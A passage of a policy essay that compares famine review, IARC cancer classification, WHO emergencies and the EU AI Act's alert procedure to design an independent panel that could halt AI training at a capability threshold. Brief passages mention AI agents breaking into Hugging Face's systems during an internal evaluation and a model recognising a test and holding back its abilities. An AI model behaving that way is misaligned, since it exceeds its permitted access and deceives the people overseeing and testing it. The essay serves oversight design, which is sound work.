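A team of analysts first classifies the area. If it appears to be in famine, the Famine Review Committee, a handful of independent experts, checks the analysis. Officials involved describe the committee as an independent quality control, according to Global Issues' *IPC Officially Declares Famine; More than Half a Million Starving in Gaza* (2025).

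War usually causes the worst famines and also prevents surveys, so the IPC has a rule for missing data. If the evidence is clear for all three thresholds, the finding is famine "with solid evidence". If it is clear for two, and analysts judge from other evidence that the area has probably crossed the third, the finding is famine "with reasonable evidence". Both count as famine, and readers learn how good the evidence is without interpreting a word like "likely".

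Weighing and measuring thousands of children to assess malnutrition is slow, so health workers in war zones often put a tape around the upper arm instead. The two methods identify different children as malnourished and usually give different totals, so the IPC uses a lower threshold, 15%, for arm measurements.

### Sudan, 2024

On 1 August 2024 the committee found famine in Zamzam, a camp in North Darfur for people who had fled Sudan's civil war. It was the committee's first such finding in more than seven years, and the famine was only the third since the monitoring system began, according to World Food Program USA's *Famine Confirmed in Sudan's North Darfur, Confirming U.N. Agencies Worst Fears* (2024). Estimates of the camp's population ranged from 400,000 to 500,000.

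Middle East Eye's *Sudan* quotes the committee's conclusion that the camp had crossed two of the three thresholds, those for malnutrition and deaths. Much of the evidence came from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, which had screened more than 46,000 children that spring and found about 30% acutely malnourished. The committee had less evidence on household food.

The committee also had two analyses to compare, one from the IPC's working group in Sudan and one from FEWS NET, a famine monitor that the US government funds. FEWS NET (2024) covered two neighbouring camps as well, Abu Shouk and Al Salam, where it considered famine possible but lacked the evidence to confirm it. The committee found famine in both that December, nearly five months after its ruling on Zamzam.

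*Global food monitor says famine has taken hold in Sudan's Darfur* (TimesLIVE, 2024) reported that UN officials hoped the finding would lead the Security Council to authorise aid deliveries across Sudan's borders. The Council passed no such resolution, but two weeks after the finding Sudan's military government agreed to reopen a crossing from Chad, though it denied that there was a famine. On 23 December the government pulled out of the IPC system, accusing it of undermining Sudan's sovereignty. The committee published its next report the day after and found famine in five areas. In November 2025 it added the besieged cities of El Fasher and Kadugli.

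The committee could continue without Sudan's cooperation because clinics, charities and satellites still supplied some evidence, but a halt panel would have almost no evidence if the developer stopped cooperating.

### Gaza, August 2025

On 22 August 2025 the IPC announced famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, as of 15 August. Over half a million people in the Gaza Strip were in phase 5 and another 1.07 million in phase 4, according to the Food Security Cluster (2025), a body that coordinates food aid. The IPC made the finding with "reasonable evidence" and published it a week after the period it described, much faster than any of the assessment panels.

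The evidence was strongest on food. Between 28% and 34% of households across the governorates reported very severe hunger in July, above the 20% threshold, according to the Food Security Portal's *State of Palestine*. The committee had only arm measurements for malnutrition. In Gaza City, the malnutrition rate by that measure had risen from 4.4% in May to 16.5% in the first half of July, just over the 15% threshold used for arm measurements. The committee inferred that deaths had crossed the third threshold.

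The Israeli government called the finding an outright lie. Its foreign ministry demanded a retraction and warned that it would take its complaints to the IPC's donors. At the UN Security Council, the United States questioned the report's credibility, while the other 14 members jointly called the famine man-made. The objections to the method were more specific:

- **The threshold.** Israel accused the IPC of halving the malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15% for Gaza. The IPC answered that the 15% figure for arm measurements had been in its manual for years and that it had used the figure elsewhere, including in Sudan.
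- **The data.** Israeli officials said that fuller figures for July put the malnutrition rate below 15%. This matters because 16.5% left little room for error.
- **The deaths.** With about a million people in the area, the threshold implies some 200 deaths a day from hunger and related disease. Gaza's health ministry was recording only a few malnutrition deaths a day. The committee's answer was that a collapsed health system misses most deaths at home and that many people who die of disease would have survived with enough food.

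The IPC has the stronger case on the threshold, since it published the rule long before the war. The dispute over deaths is harder to settle. The committee's inference is plausible, but the gap between recorded deaths and the threshold is so large that the inference rests on judgement. The "reasonable evidence" label exists for such cases, but most headlines announced a famine without that qualification.

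Israel also accused the IPC of bias, but the committee's record makes that harder to believe. In June 2024 it reviewed a FEWS NET analysis that found famine in northern Gaza possible that April, and refused to endorse it because the evidence was too uncertain. In March 2024 the committee had itself projected that famine was imminent in the north. It did not find one after more aid arrived, though a forecast can look like a false alarm afterwards if it prompts people to act.

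The IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) described the famine as "entirely man-made", wrote that "the time for debate and hesitation has passed", and called for an immediate, large-scale response. Such statements are reasonable from anyone who has found a famine, but they go beyond the three numbers and made it easier for critics to portray the committee's members as campaigners. A halt panel would do better to keep to the agreed text and leave appeals to others.

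In North Gaza Governorate, by contrast, limited evidence led to a milder finding than in Gaza Governorate. Conditions there were probably as bad or worse, according to a copy of the IPC's announcement, but the area was the hardest to reach and data were scarce, so the analysis team kept its classification at phase 4.

A ceasefire began on 10 October 2025, and more food came in. On 19 December the IPC reported that no part of Gaza was still in famine, although about 1.6 million people faced crisis levels of hunger or worse. The report doesn't show whether the August ruling was correct, because a famine can end when aid arrives, but Israel took it as vindication. A second test of an AI model could likewise fail to show whether a halt panel had ruled correctly, if the developer had patched or retrained the model in the meantime.

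The most successful pressure on a famine monitor came from its funder, the US government. In December 2024 FEWS NET warned of famine in the far north of Gaza. The US ambassador to Israel publicly objected that the report used an outdated population figure, and FEWS NET withdrew it within days. A month later an American freeze on foreign aid took its website offline. The ambassador may have had a point about the population figure, but a monitor funded by one government is badly placed to resist that government even when that government is wrong.

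### How an AI panel compares

| | WHO emergency committee | Famine Review Committee | Panel on the 24-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Three criteria without numbers | Three numbers, with a published substitute for one | One number with a long definition |
| Evidence | Case reports and laboratory tests, from governments and others | Household surveys, screenings of children, death records | Tests on a model that the developer supplies |
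| Speed | Declarations came 2 days (2026) and 350 days (2019) after the two Ebola outbreaks were announced | A week after the period covered, in Gaza | About four weeks, if the proposed timetable works |
| Final decision | The Director-General | The committee, on the finding; others decide on the response | The panel, and the halt follows automatically |
| Main pressure | Affected governments that fear travel and trade restrictions | Governments at war, and funders | The developer, its government and its rivals |

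The Famine Review Committee is the closer model. It rules on a factual question using numbers it did not choose for the case, and nobody can overrule it. When the numbers are agreed in advance, a government that dislikes the ruling usually attacks the evidence. With the arm measurements, Israel could attack the threshold as well, because few people outside the field had heard of this substitute test. A halt agreement should list any fallback test and its threshold in a text that governments sign, because publishing them in a technical manual would not be enough.

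The biggest limit of the comparison, though, is that outsiders can see people falling ill and dying whether or not their government cooperates. Doctors in Kampala could confirm two Ebola cases without asking the Congo for anything. Under the health regulations, the WHO can also act on reports from other sources, and a government has 24 hours to respond to a request to verify them. If the government refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other countries.

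An unreleased model's abilities, by contrast, show up only when somebody runs it, and the developer decides who can. Outsiders sometimes learn of them another way, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, but by then the harm has started. A test can also miss an ability, for example because the model recognised the test and held back, which a virus can't do. Success on a three-day task is therefore good evidence of ability, provided the model did not cheat, while failure is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing.

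Famine thresholds also measure harm that has already happened. Researchers later estimated that about 260,000 people died in Somalia's famine of 2010 to 2012, around half of them before the UN declared it. A capability threshold is supposed to stop training before anybody gets hurt, so the panel would have no deaths to cite as evidence and would find it harder to persuade doubters.

The consequences also differ. A famine finding brings appeals for aid, and an emergency declaration brings recommendations that governments are free to ignore. A false alarm from either can waste money or hurt trade, but it doesn't automatically shut anything down. That is partly why Tedros could act on ten confirmed cases, eight in the Congo and two in Uganda, whereas a panel whose finding stops a training run would need more evidence.

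The two-out-of-three rule may be the most useful thing to borrow. Suppose the halt agreement uses three independent tests, each as good as the one in the earlier example, which flags 90% of models that have crossed the threshold and 20% of those that have not. The panel rules yes if at least two tests flag the model:

| Rule | Models that have crossed and get a yes | Models that have not crossed and get a yes |
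|---|---|---|
| One test | 90% | 20% |
| Two flags out of three | 97% | 10% |
| One test missing, both others must flag | 81% | 4% |
| One test missing and counted as a flag | 99% | 36% |

Requiring two out of three tests to be positive gives fewer false alarms and fewer misses than a single test. In practice the tests would share some errors, so the gain would be smaller but still worthwhile.

The last two rows show what happens when a developer withholds one test. If the panel requires both remaining tests to flag the model, a model that has crossed the threshold becomes about seven times as likely to avoid a yes (19% against 3%). This rewards the developer for hiding evidence, much as North Gaza's inaccessibility led to a milder finding. If the panel counts the missing test as a flag, withholding it works against the developer, especially one whose model has not crossed the threshold.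 The panel should do this only when the developer is to blame. If the tester loses the records or the tasks leak, the panel should run a replacement test.

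## How IARC's classifications were attacked

Governments at war attacked the famine findings, but a panel that rules on AI models would more often face a company with a product to defend, money for lawyers and years to fight. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the WHO's cancer agency, faced one after it classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in March 2015. Monsanto, which sold glyphosate as Roundup, fought the classification for years. The dispute drew in regulators, the US Congress and tens of thousands of plaintiffs, and the US Supreme Court ruled on part of it in June 2026.

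An IARC classification does not ban anything, but a California law had long required companies to warn customers about substances that IARC classified as carcinogens. When a few visiting scientists classified glyphosate that way, the duty to warn applied automatically. A conditional halt would work in much the same way.

### How a working group reaches a classification

IARC invites a new working group for each volume of its *Monographs*, the series in which it publishes its findings. IARC (2019) sets out the procedure in the Preamble to the series:

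1. About a year ahead, IARC announces the substances and calls for data and experts.
2. It chooses members who know the subject and have no conflict of interest. Two months before the meeting it publishes their names with a summary of their declared interests, and asks outsiders not to contact them.
3. The members review the evidence on cancer in humans, cancer in animals, and mechanisms, meaning the ways a substance might cause cancer, such as damaging DNA. With few exceptions they use only published studies.
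4. They meet for about eight days. Subgroups rate each line of evidence, and the whole group then agrees on a category.
5. IARC publishes a summary within about a month and aims to publish the full volume after nine.

Experts with a conflict of interest can attend as "invited specialists", who join the discussion but do not write about the cancer data or take part in the evaluation. Companies and other interested parties can send observers.

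The members rate the human and animal evidence as sufficient, limited, inadequate, or suggesting that the substance does not cause cancer. "Limited" evidence in humans means that a causal link is credible but that chance, bias or some other factor could explain the result. The members rate mechanistic evidence as strong, limited or inadequate. A rule then combines the ratings:

| Category | Usual basis |
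|---|---|
| Group 1, carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in humans |
| Group 2A, probably carcinogenic | At least two of: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, strong mechanistic evidence. At least one must come from exposed people or human cells |
| Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic | Only one of the three |
| Group 3, not classifiable | Everything else |

A group may depart from the rule in exceptional cases if it gives its reasons. It tries to reach consensus, which the Preamble defines as broad agreement, not necessarily unanimity, and the chair may poll the members. If they still differ substantially, the volume may summarise the rival interpretations and how much support each had. A halt agreement should make this summary compulsory, because a company will look for signs of a split whether or not the panel reports one.

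"Probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning here, unlike the IPCC's "likely". They only rank the strength of the evidence.

### Hazard and risk

IARC's working groups assess only hazard, meaning whether something can cause cancer. They leave risk, the probability of cancer at a given level of exposure, to other bodies. They identify hazards even where the risk looks low, because many people may be exposed at low levels and the amount of exposure may be unknown.

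A category therefore reflects how sure the scientists are that a substance can cause cancer, not how many cancers it causes. Tobacco, plutonium and processed meat are all in Group 1, as IARC (2018) pointed out in a note for its governing bodies. The groups did not measure risk, but the full title of the *Monographs* referred to the evaluation of carcinogenic "risks" until 2019, when IARC changed the word to "hazards".

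A ruling on the 24-hour trigger would have the same limitation.

### The glyphosate ruling

Sixteen members met in Lyon from 3 to 10 March 2015 and classified five pesticides. Guyton, Loomis and colleagues (2015), in *Carcinogenicity of tetrachlorvinphos, parathion, malathion, diazinon, and glyphosate*, summarised the evidence ten days later. For glyphosate it came to this:

- **Humans: limited.** Studies in the United States, Canada and Sweden compared people who had non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, with people who did not. Those who had worked with glyphosate were more likely to have the disease. But the Agricultural Health Study, which follows pesticide users in Iowa and North Carolina over time, found no significant increase.
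- **Animals: sufficient.** In one study of male mice, a rare kidney cancer became more common as the dose rose, and in another a cancer of the blood vessels did. Male rats in two studies developed more benign tumours of the pancreas.
- **Mechanisms: strong.** Glyphosate damaged DNA and chromosomes in mammals and in human cells, and caused oxidative stress, a chemical imbalance that can injure cells. Tests for mutations in bacteria were negative.

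According to slides by Guyton (2017), an IARC toxicologist, the working group pooled the human studies, including the Agricultural Health Study, and estimated that exposure raised the rate of lymphoma by a factor of 1.3 (95% interval 1.03 to 1.65). The interval only just excludes 1, which would mean no increase, so "limited" seems a fair description of the human evidence. Limited evidence in humans and sufficient evidence in animals together give Group 2A, and the working group thought the mechanistic evidence independently supported the same classification.

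### Why other agencies disagreed

In November 2015 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans. Aidala, Burchi and Hansen note that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has repeatedly concluded over several decades that glyphosate is "not likely to be carcinogenic". In May 2016 a joint panel of the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on pesticide residues found that glyphosate in the diet was unlikely to pose a cancer risk.

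EFSA's director attributed the disagreement largely to IARC's "screening aim", which allows glyphosate, red meat and frying at high temperatures to share a category (FoodNavigator's *EFSA defends its stance on glyphosate as the war of words continues* (2016)). This explains why the residue panel differed from IARC, since a substance can be a hazard without being a risk at the levels found in food, but it doesn't explain why EFSA did, because EFSA had also ruled on hazard and reached the opposite conclusion.

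The agencies had assessed different evidence. EFSA evaluated pure glyphosate, while IARC also considered studies of the products that farmers spray, which contain other chemicals. In the full IARC volume, *Some Organophosphate Insecticides and Herbicides* (2017), the working group noted that glyphosate alone had less effect on cell growth and death than the commercial products, or none. The regulators also had unpublished company studies that IARC's rules excluded. EFSA and IARC interpreted the animal results differently as well. IARC's group gave weight to tumours that became more common as the dose rose. EFSA set these trends aside, partly because they appeared at very high doses and mostly disappeared when researchers compared each dosed group with the undosed animals.

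Scientists can reasonably disagree about all three choices, and none of the agencies had to change its methods to match the others. A panel ruling on the 24-hour trigger could face the same problem if a national testing institute assessed the model with its safeguards on, used the developer's own results, and announced that the model was well short of 24 hours.

### Monsanto's campaign

IARC announces the substances it will review a year ahead, which gave Monsanto time to prepare. In February 2015, a month before IARC's meeting on glyphosate, a Monsanto employee proposed in an internal email that the company save money by ghostwriting parts of a new scientific review. Outside experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled a 2000 review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro this way, according to California Insider's *Journal retracts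 paper often cited in saying Roundup ingredient glyphosate is safe*. The email became public because cancer patients sued and a court released the company's files.

After the ruling, Monsanto's *Talking Points on the IARC Assessment of Glyphosate* (2016) answered IARC's summary point by point, relying heavily on the Agricultural Health Study. Forbes published an article attacking IARC on its website, then removed it after it emerged that Monsanto had ghostwritten it. Williams and other scientists then published *A review of the carcinogenic potential of glyphosate* (2016), a critique by "four independent expert panels". The journal later attached a notice of concern because the authors had not fully disclosed the role of Monsanto's staff and contractors.

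Monsanto also targeted the scientists. Its lawyers sent the same letter to all the working group members from outside the United States, asking for their files from the meeting, Le Monde reported. After members complained of pressure, IARC (2017) reminded all parties not to intimidate them.

The review by Williams, Kroes and Munro concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans, and people who thought glyphosate was safe cited it for 25 years. The journal retracted it in late 2025, eight years after the court documents came out (Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025)). Nestle (2026) lists reasons for the retraction, including that it was unclear which parts Monsanto's employees had written and that the authors may have received undisclosed payments from the company. The EPA said its new assessment of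 glyphosate, due for public comment in 2026, would not rely on the paper (The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025)).

In July 2026 a large group of toxicologists asked the journal to reverse its retraction of the paper (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*). The retraction is about who wrote the paper, and it doesn't show that glyphosate causes cancer. But it means that a company was involved in a review that looked independent for 25 years. A halt panel that relies on published reviews of a model should ask who drafted them.

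### Whom the confidentiality kept out

In October 2017 a Reuters journalist compared a draft of the glyphosate volume with the published version and reported that IARC had edited out findings that did not point to cancer. IARC replied that most of the changes concerned a review article co-written by a Monsanto scientist. The working group had decided that the article gave too little information for anyone to check it, and had rewritten the text together during the meeting.

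IARC does not release drafts or say who changed what, to protect members from interference. The US National Research Council does the same. But observers at IARC meetings can see all the drafts, and Monsanto had an observer at the meeting. The journalist got the draft from Monsanto. So the rule kept the drafts from the public but not from the company with most at stake, and it left IARC unable to prove its account of the changes.

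A halt panel has good reason to keep its deliberations private until it rules, since a leaked draft could move share prices and invite pressure on undecided members. After the ruling, secrecy mainly helps the panel's critics, so the panel could then publish a list of the substantive changes made after the developer saw the draft, with the reason for each. A four-week timetable would also give the developer far less time to prepare a campaign than Monsanto had.

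### The cohort data that nobody had published

Aaron Blair, who chaired IARC's working group on glyphosate, was also a principal investigator of the Agricultural Health Study. The study was the largest on glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and by 2015 his team had newer, unpublished results that again showed no link. Blair knew of these results, but the working group did not use them. Monsanto's lawyers obtained the draft papers when they questioned him under oath in 2017.

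IARC answered that the group had considered everything the study had published, and that the study's lack of an association did not outweigh the positive results elsewhere. The update did not appear until 2017, 30 months after the ruling. According to Domel, who writes for the Texas Farm Bureau, a farming lobby, Blair said the data would have altered IARC's analysis. IARC (2018) wrote in a letter to Congress that when lawyers asked Blair whether anything they had shown him had changed the opinions he held at the meeting, he said no. Both answers can be true if the new figures would have lowered the pooled estimate without changing his view of the evidence as a whole.

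IARC's rule of relying on public studies has a sound purpose, because it lets outsiders check the findings. But it also meant that the group classified glyphosate using figures its chair knew were out of date. IARC could have postponed the decision until the updated figures were published.

The critics have a better case on the animal evidence. Tarone (2018), in *On the International Agency for Research on Cancer classification of glyphosate*, accepted IARC's criteria and choice of studies for the sake of argument, but still concluded that the group had summarised the rodent results incompletely. Kabat (2022), in *Crucial misrepresentations about glyphosate continue to threaten agriculture*, quotes Tarone's charge that the group could find sufficient evidence of cancer in animals only by leaving out results favourable to glyphosate. The review article that the group set aside covered 14 rodent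 studies. Its authors had industry ties, but regulators had seen full reports of many such studies and IARC's group had not.

IARC's combining rule makes it possible to work out how much the critics would have to win:

| Humans | Animals | Mechanisms | Category under the 2019 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong | 2A, as in 2015 |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells | 2A |
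| Limited | Limited | Strong | 2A |
| Inadequate | Limited | Strong | 2B |
| Limited | Limited | Limited | 2B |

If the cohort data had lowered the human evidence to "inadequate", glyphosate would probably have stayed in Group 2A. It would probably also have stayed there if Tarone is right about the animal evidence. To change the classification, the critics need to be right about two of the three lines of evidence. The 2015 group applied the older Preamble (IARC 2006), but that rule seems to have worked similarly, since the group put the insecticide diazinon in Group 2A with limited evidence in both humans and animals. A panel could publish a table like this with its ruling, so that readers can see which objections would change the answer.

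The 2019 Preamble relaxed the rule a little. For pesticides and medicines, the working group may now use a company's unpublished studies if the company makes them public through a regulator by a set date. The studies must also have enough detail for the group to judge their quality and whether the company has reported selectively. The American Chemistry Council, an industry association, still objects that IARC bars most unpublished studies while refusing outside peer review of its own conclusions. IARC regards the meeting as the peer review, but the people who review the drafts there also vote on the result, so the objection has some force.

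A halt panel could not work from published studies alone, but it could adapt IARC's condition on evidence by refusing to count any result that a developer supplies only as a summary. It should also require members to declare unpublished results they know about, and then decide whether to wait for them.

### Paid work and public funding

Christopher Portier, an American scientist, attended the glyphosate meeting as an invited specialist because he worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. Soon after the ruling he became a paid consultant to lawyers suing Monsanto. Critics said he had steered the finding. IARC replied that it knew of no contract with the lawyers at the time of the meeting, that he took no part in the evaluation, and that nobody present, including Monsanto's observer, had reported undue influence from him.

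Nothing public contradicts IARC on this. But Portier's later contract made an ordinary meeting look suspicious, and the drafts could not dispel the suspicion because they were confidential. In the 2019 Preamble, IARC asks working group members to avoid consulting and other paid activities related to the substance until the full volume is published. That period is short compared with the decade of lawsuits over glyphosate, and the request covers only working group members, so it would not have applied to Portier. For several years after a ruling, a halt agreement should bar both members and advisers from paid work for the developer, its rivals, or anyone suing them, and it should pay them enough to make that fair.

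The US government was a more awkward opponent because it also helped fund the programme. The National Cancer Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had funded the *Monographs* for over thirty years. In September 2016 the chairman of a House committee wrote to the head of the NIH about that money. The House science committee sent IARC critical letters in November and December 2017 and held a hearing in February 2018. IARC's director defended the ruling in his replies. In the 2018 note for IARC's governing bodies, he added that the programme's latest funding proposal had received close to the best possible score in NIH's evaluation.

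The United States, which helped found IARC in 1965, then left the WHO in January 2026. IARC can continue because it has its own governing council and budget, but the council is open to WHO members, so the American seat is in doubt. The withdrawal was not about glyphosate, and a halt panel could likewise lose a major funder for reasons unrelated to its rulings. States could guard against this by paying several years' contributions into a common fund when they join, with no refund if they leave.

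### When the public hears more than the panel found

In October 2015 another working group put processed meat in Group 1 and red meat in Group 2A. It estimated that eating 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%. Many headlines compared bacon with cigarettes, since both were in the same category. The WHO cited estimates at the time that diets high in processed meat cause about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide and tobacco about a million.

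Even Retraction Watch, a site that covers scientific misconduct, reported that IARC had classified glyphosate as "possibly" carcinogenic, one category below its actual classification of "probably" carcinogenic.

Some critics have said that IARC thinks everything causes cancer, because it had found only one of about 1,000 substances to be probably not carcinogenic. IARC's director reasonably answered that the programme picks substances that people already suspect, and that it classified only 12% of them in Group 1 (carcinogenic to humans) and half in Group 3 (not classifiable). A halt panel will have a similar problem because it will mostly see models that have already failed a first test, so it should publish how many it clears.

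In 2017 the WHO's member states asked it to coordinate its assessments of hazard and risk better. The assessments of the sweetener aspartame are an example of such coordination. On 14 July 2023 IARC announced that it had put aspartame in Group 2B. The same day, a separate WHO and FAO panel on food additives kept its existing limit of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. According to the joint announcement, an adult weighing 70 kilograms would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans of diet soda a day to exceed the limit. But the classification had leaked about two weeks earlier, so the first headlines reported the hazard without the risk.

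A halt panel could copy the joint announcement. On the day it rules that a model has crossed the 24-hour trigger, another body could publish an assessment of how much harm the model might do in practice, without changing the panel's ruling.

### The warning that California attached

Proposition 65, which California voters passed in 1986, requires the state to list substances that cause cancer, including those that IARC identifies as causing cancer in humans or animals. A year after a listing, businesses must warn people before exposing them to the substance. The law exempts exposures too low to pose a significant risk, so it adds a test of risk to IARC's finding of hazard.

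California listed glyphosate in July 2017. Lauren Zeise, one of the 16 members of the working group, by then headed the state agency that keeps the list. The law required her agency to list glyphosate, but a halt agreement would do better to exclude from the panel anyone who works for a body that must act on its ruling.

Monsanto sued over California's listing of glyphosate and lost. A state appeals court held in 2018 that California had not unlawfully handed its lawmaking to a foreign body. Farm groups and Monsanto also challenged the cancer warning the state required, which a federal judge blocked in February 2018, before it took effect, and permanently in 2020. A federal appeals court agreed in November 2023 by two votes to one. Under the First Amendment, the government can normally make a company print a message only if it is purely factual and uncontroversial. The majority thought a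 cancer warning on glyphosate was neither, because the EPA and most other regulators disagreed with IARC.

The standard warning said that the substance was "known to the State of California to cause cancer", but IARC had only said "probably". California offered softer versions, one of which mentioned the EPA's view, and the court rejected those too. Glyphosate stayed on the list, but sellers did not have to warn anybody. A company can therefore escape the consequence of a panel's finding even if it cannot overturn the finding, especially when the consequence goes further than the finding did.

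Many of the patients' lawsuits argued that Monsanto should have put a cancer warning on the label. Federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and courts disagreed about whether a jury's verdict counted as such a requirement. Federal appeals courts for the western and south-eastern states, and state courts in Oregon and California, had let the claims proceed, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims* (2026).

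On 25 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Monsanto v. Durnell* that a state cannot penalise a company for leaving a cancer warning off a label that the EPA approved without one. The Court reversed a Missouri judgment of more than $1 million for John Durnell, who had developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma (Frantz Ward, *U.S. Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims Challenging EPA-Approved Labeling*, 2026). Justice Kavanaugh wrote for a majority of seven, and Justices Jackson and Gorsuch dissented. The majority included Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, according to Hjelmaas in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, so the vote did not follow the Court's usual ideological lines.

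The decision could greatly reduce the company's liability in tens of thousands of pending cases (Michigan Public's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026)). The Court's reasoning doesn't seem to cover claims that don't depend on the label, such as claims that the product itself was defective.

The justices ruled that federal law gives the EPA control of the label, without deciding whether glyphosate causes cancer. IARC's classification still stands, and Californian law still relies on it for the state's list. If a halt agreement names one panel while a national law leaves the same question to a domestic regulator, a developer's lawyers will go to the regulator instead. Each country that joins would therefore need to give the panel's rulings force in its own law before the first case, and to set out what happens when its regulator disagrees.

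## What follows from a ruling when the panel cannot enforce it

If the panel rules that a model has met the 24-hour trigger, but the developer's government has never made such rulings legally binding, the developer can carry on training, and none of the model panels could do anything about it.

Findings without legal force sometimes change what governments and companies do. Governments can ignore a WHO emergency declaration, and Californian law attached a warning to IARC's classifications only until the courts intervened. Scientific bodies that advise on chemicals, the ozone layer and fishing have longer records, however. Among the AI panels, the EU's Scientific Panel comes closest to ruling on halt triggers, because a regulator at least has to look at its warnings.

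### The qualified alert

*Article 90* of the EU's AI Act lets the panel issue a qualified alert when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" behind those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an alert that a model meets the conditions can lead the European Commission to designate it as a model with systemic risk, and its provider must then assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model.

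The systemic-risk ground is useful for a developer whose model falls below the threshold. Today's frontier models are presumably well past it, so an alert about them would have to show a concrete risk. A finding that a model had reached a 24-hour time horizon would not be enough, because it describes only a hazard.

The alert has to name the provider's point of contact and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. Once a majority of members has voted for it, the European Commission's 2025 regulation prescribes these steps:

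1. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, where it can also correct or withdraw it.
2. The AI Office may ask for more information. The alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it.
3. Within two weeks of receiving the complete alert, the AI Office decides whether to use its powers. If it decides not to, it closes the alert.
4. If it goes ahead, it first informs the AI Board, where the member states sit. The secretariat then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission.

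The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for company information or a national authority's request for the panel's help. The regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert, so 31 scientists could warn of a risk to the whole EU and be told only that the alert was closed. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, subject to protections for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but it is unclear whether an alert counts as an opinion or a recommendation.

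If the AI Office does act, it has three sets of powers:

| Article | What the Commission can do | In the 24-hour case |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information by a deadline | It obtains the developer's own test results |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, if need be with outside experts | It can measure the time horizon for itself |
| 93 | Request that the provider meet its legal duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | EU customers may lose access to the model |

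The Commission can demand risk reduction only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer first. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. ECO reported that Virkkunen told journalists the first actions are always requests for information, though investigations can follow. So an alert would probably start a negotiation, which might last months.

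The panel does not seem to have issued an alert by late November 2026. The European Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, and its account of the meeting on 23 November both describe work on loss-of-control incidents, and neither mentions an alert. This is weak evidence, since the regulation does not require the AI Office to announce alerts. But the AI Office was already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic by then, so it would have learned little from an alert about the same incidents.

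Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models for the year before it gained full investigative powers in August 2026. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel's members until 1 June 2026, so the panel could not have sent an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

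### Models that are not on the market

An alert would do little to stop a training run, because the AI Act regulates the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release (quoted in Open Future, 2025). Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, adds that Article 2(8) excludes testing before release. He concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack on Hugging Face probably fell outside the Act's reporting duties, because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. He calls the gap structural, because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

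Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", as quoted by PPC Land. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025), the lifecycle includes whatever the same developer then does to the model, before or after release. Another firm, Freshfields, notes that providers of models with systemic risk must assess risks and keep the model secure throughout the lifecycle.

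These positions can both hold if release creates the duties, which then apply retroactively from the start of training. On that reading, a developer that intends to sell a model in the EU has to take care from the first day of training, while one that keeps its best model in-house has no duties to the AI Office, although the 24-hour trigger would cover that model.

None of the measures in Article 93 mentions training. The Commission might argue that reducing a risk includes pausing further training of a model already on sale, since it is still the same model, but nobody has tested this argument. A new pre-training run would presumably count as a new model, so the argument would not cover it. Even after a recall, the harshest measure, the developer would still have the model and could keep training it and sell it outside Europe.

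### A chemicals committee that can vote

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 is a treaty against persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that last for years, build up in animals and travel far from where people use them. Its Review Committee has 31 experts, whom governments nominate. When a country proposes a chemical, the committee works in stages over successive annual meetings:

1. It screens the chemical against written criteria. A chemical counts as persistent, for example, if half of it remains after two months in water or six months in soil.
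2. It writes a risk profile, which covers whether the chemical is likely to cause significant harm far from its source.
3. It examines possible controls, with their costs and the available substitutes.
4. It recommends whether the treaty's members should list the chemical for elimination or restriction.

Costs are considered only at the third stage, so they should not influence the finding on harm. Members seek consensus, but a two-thirds majority can decide if they cannot agree.

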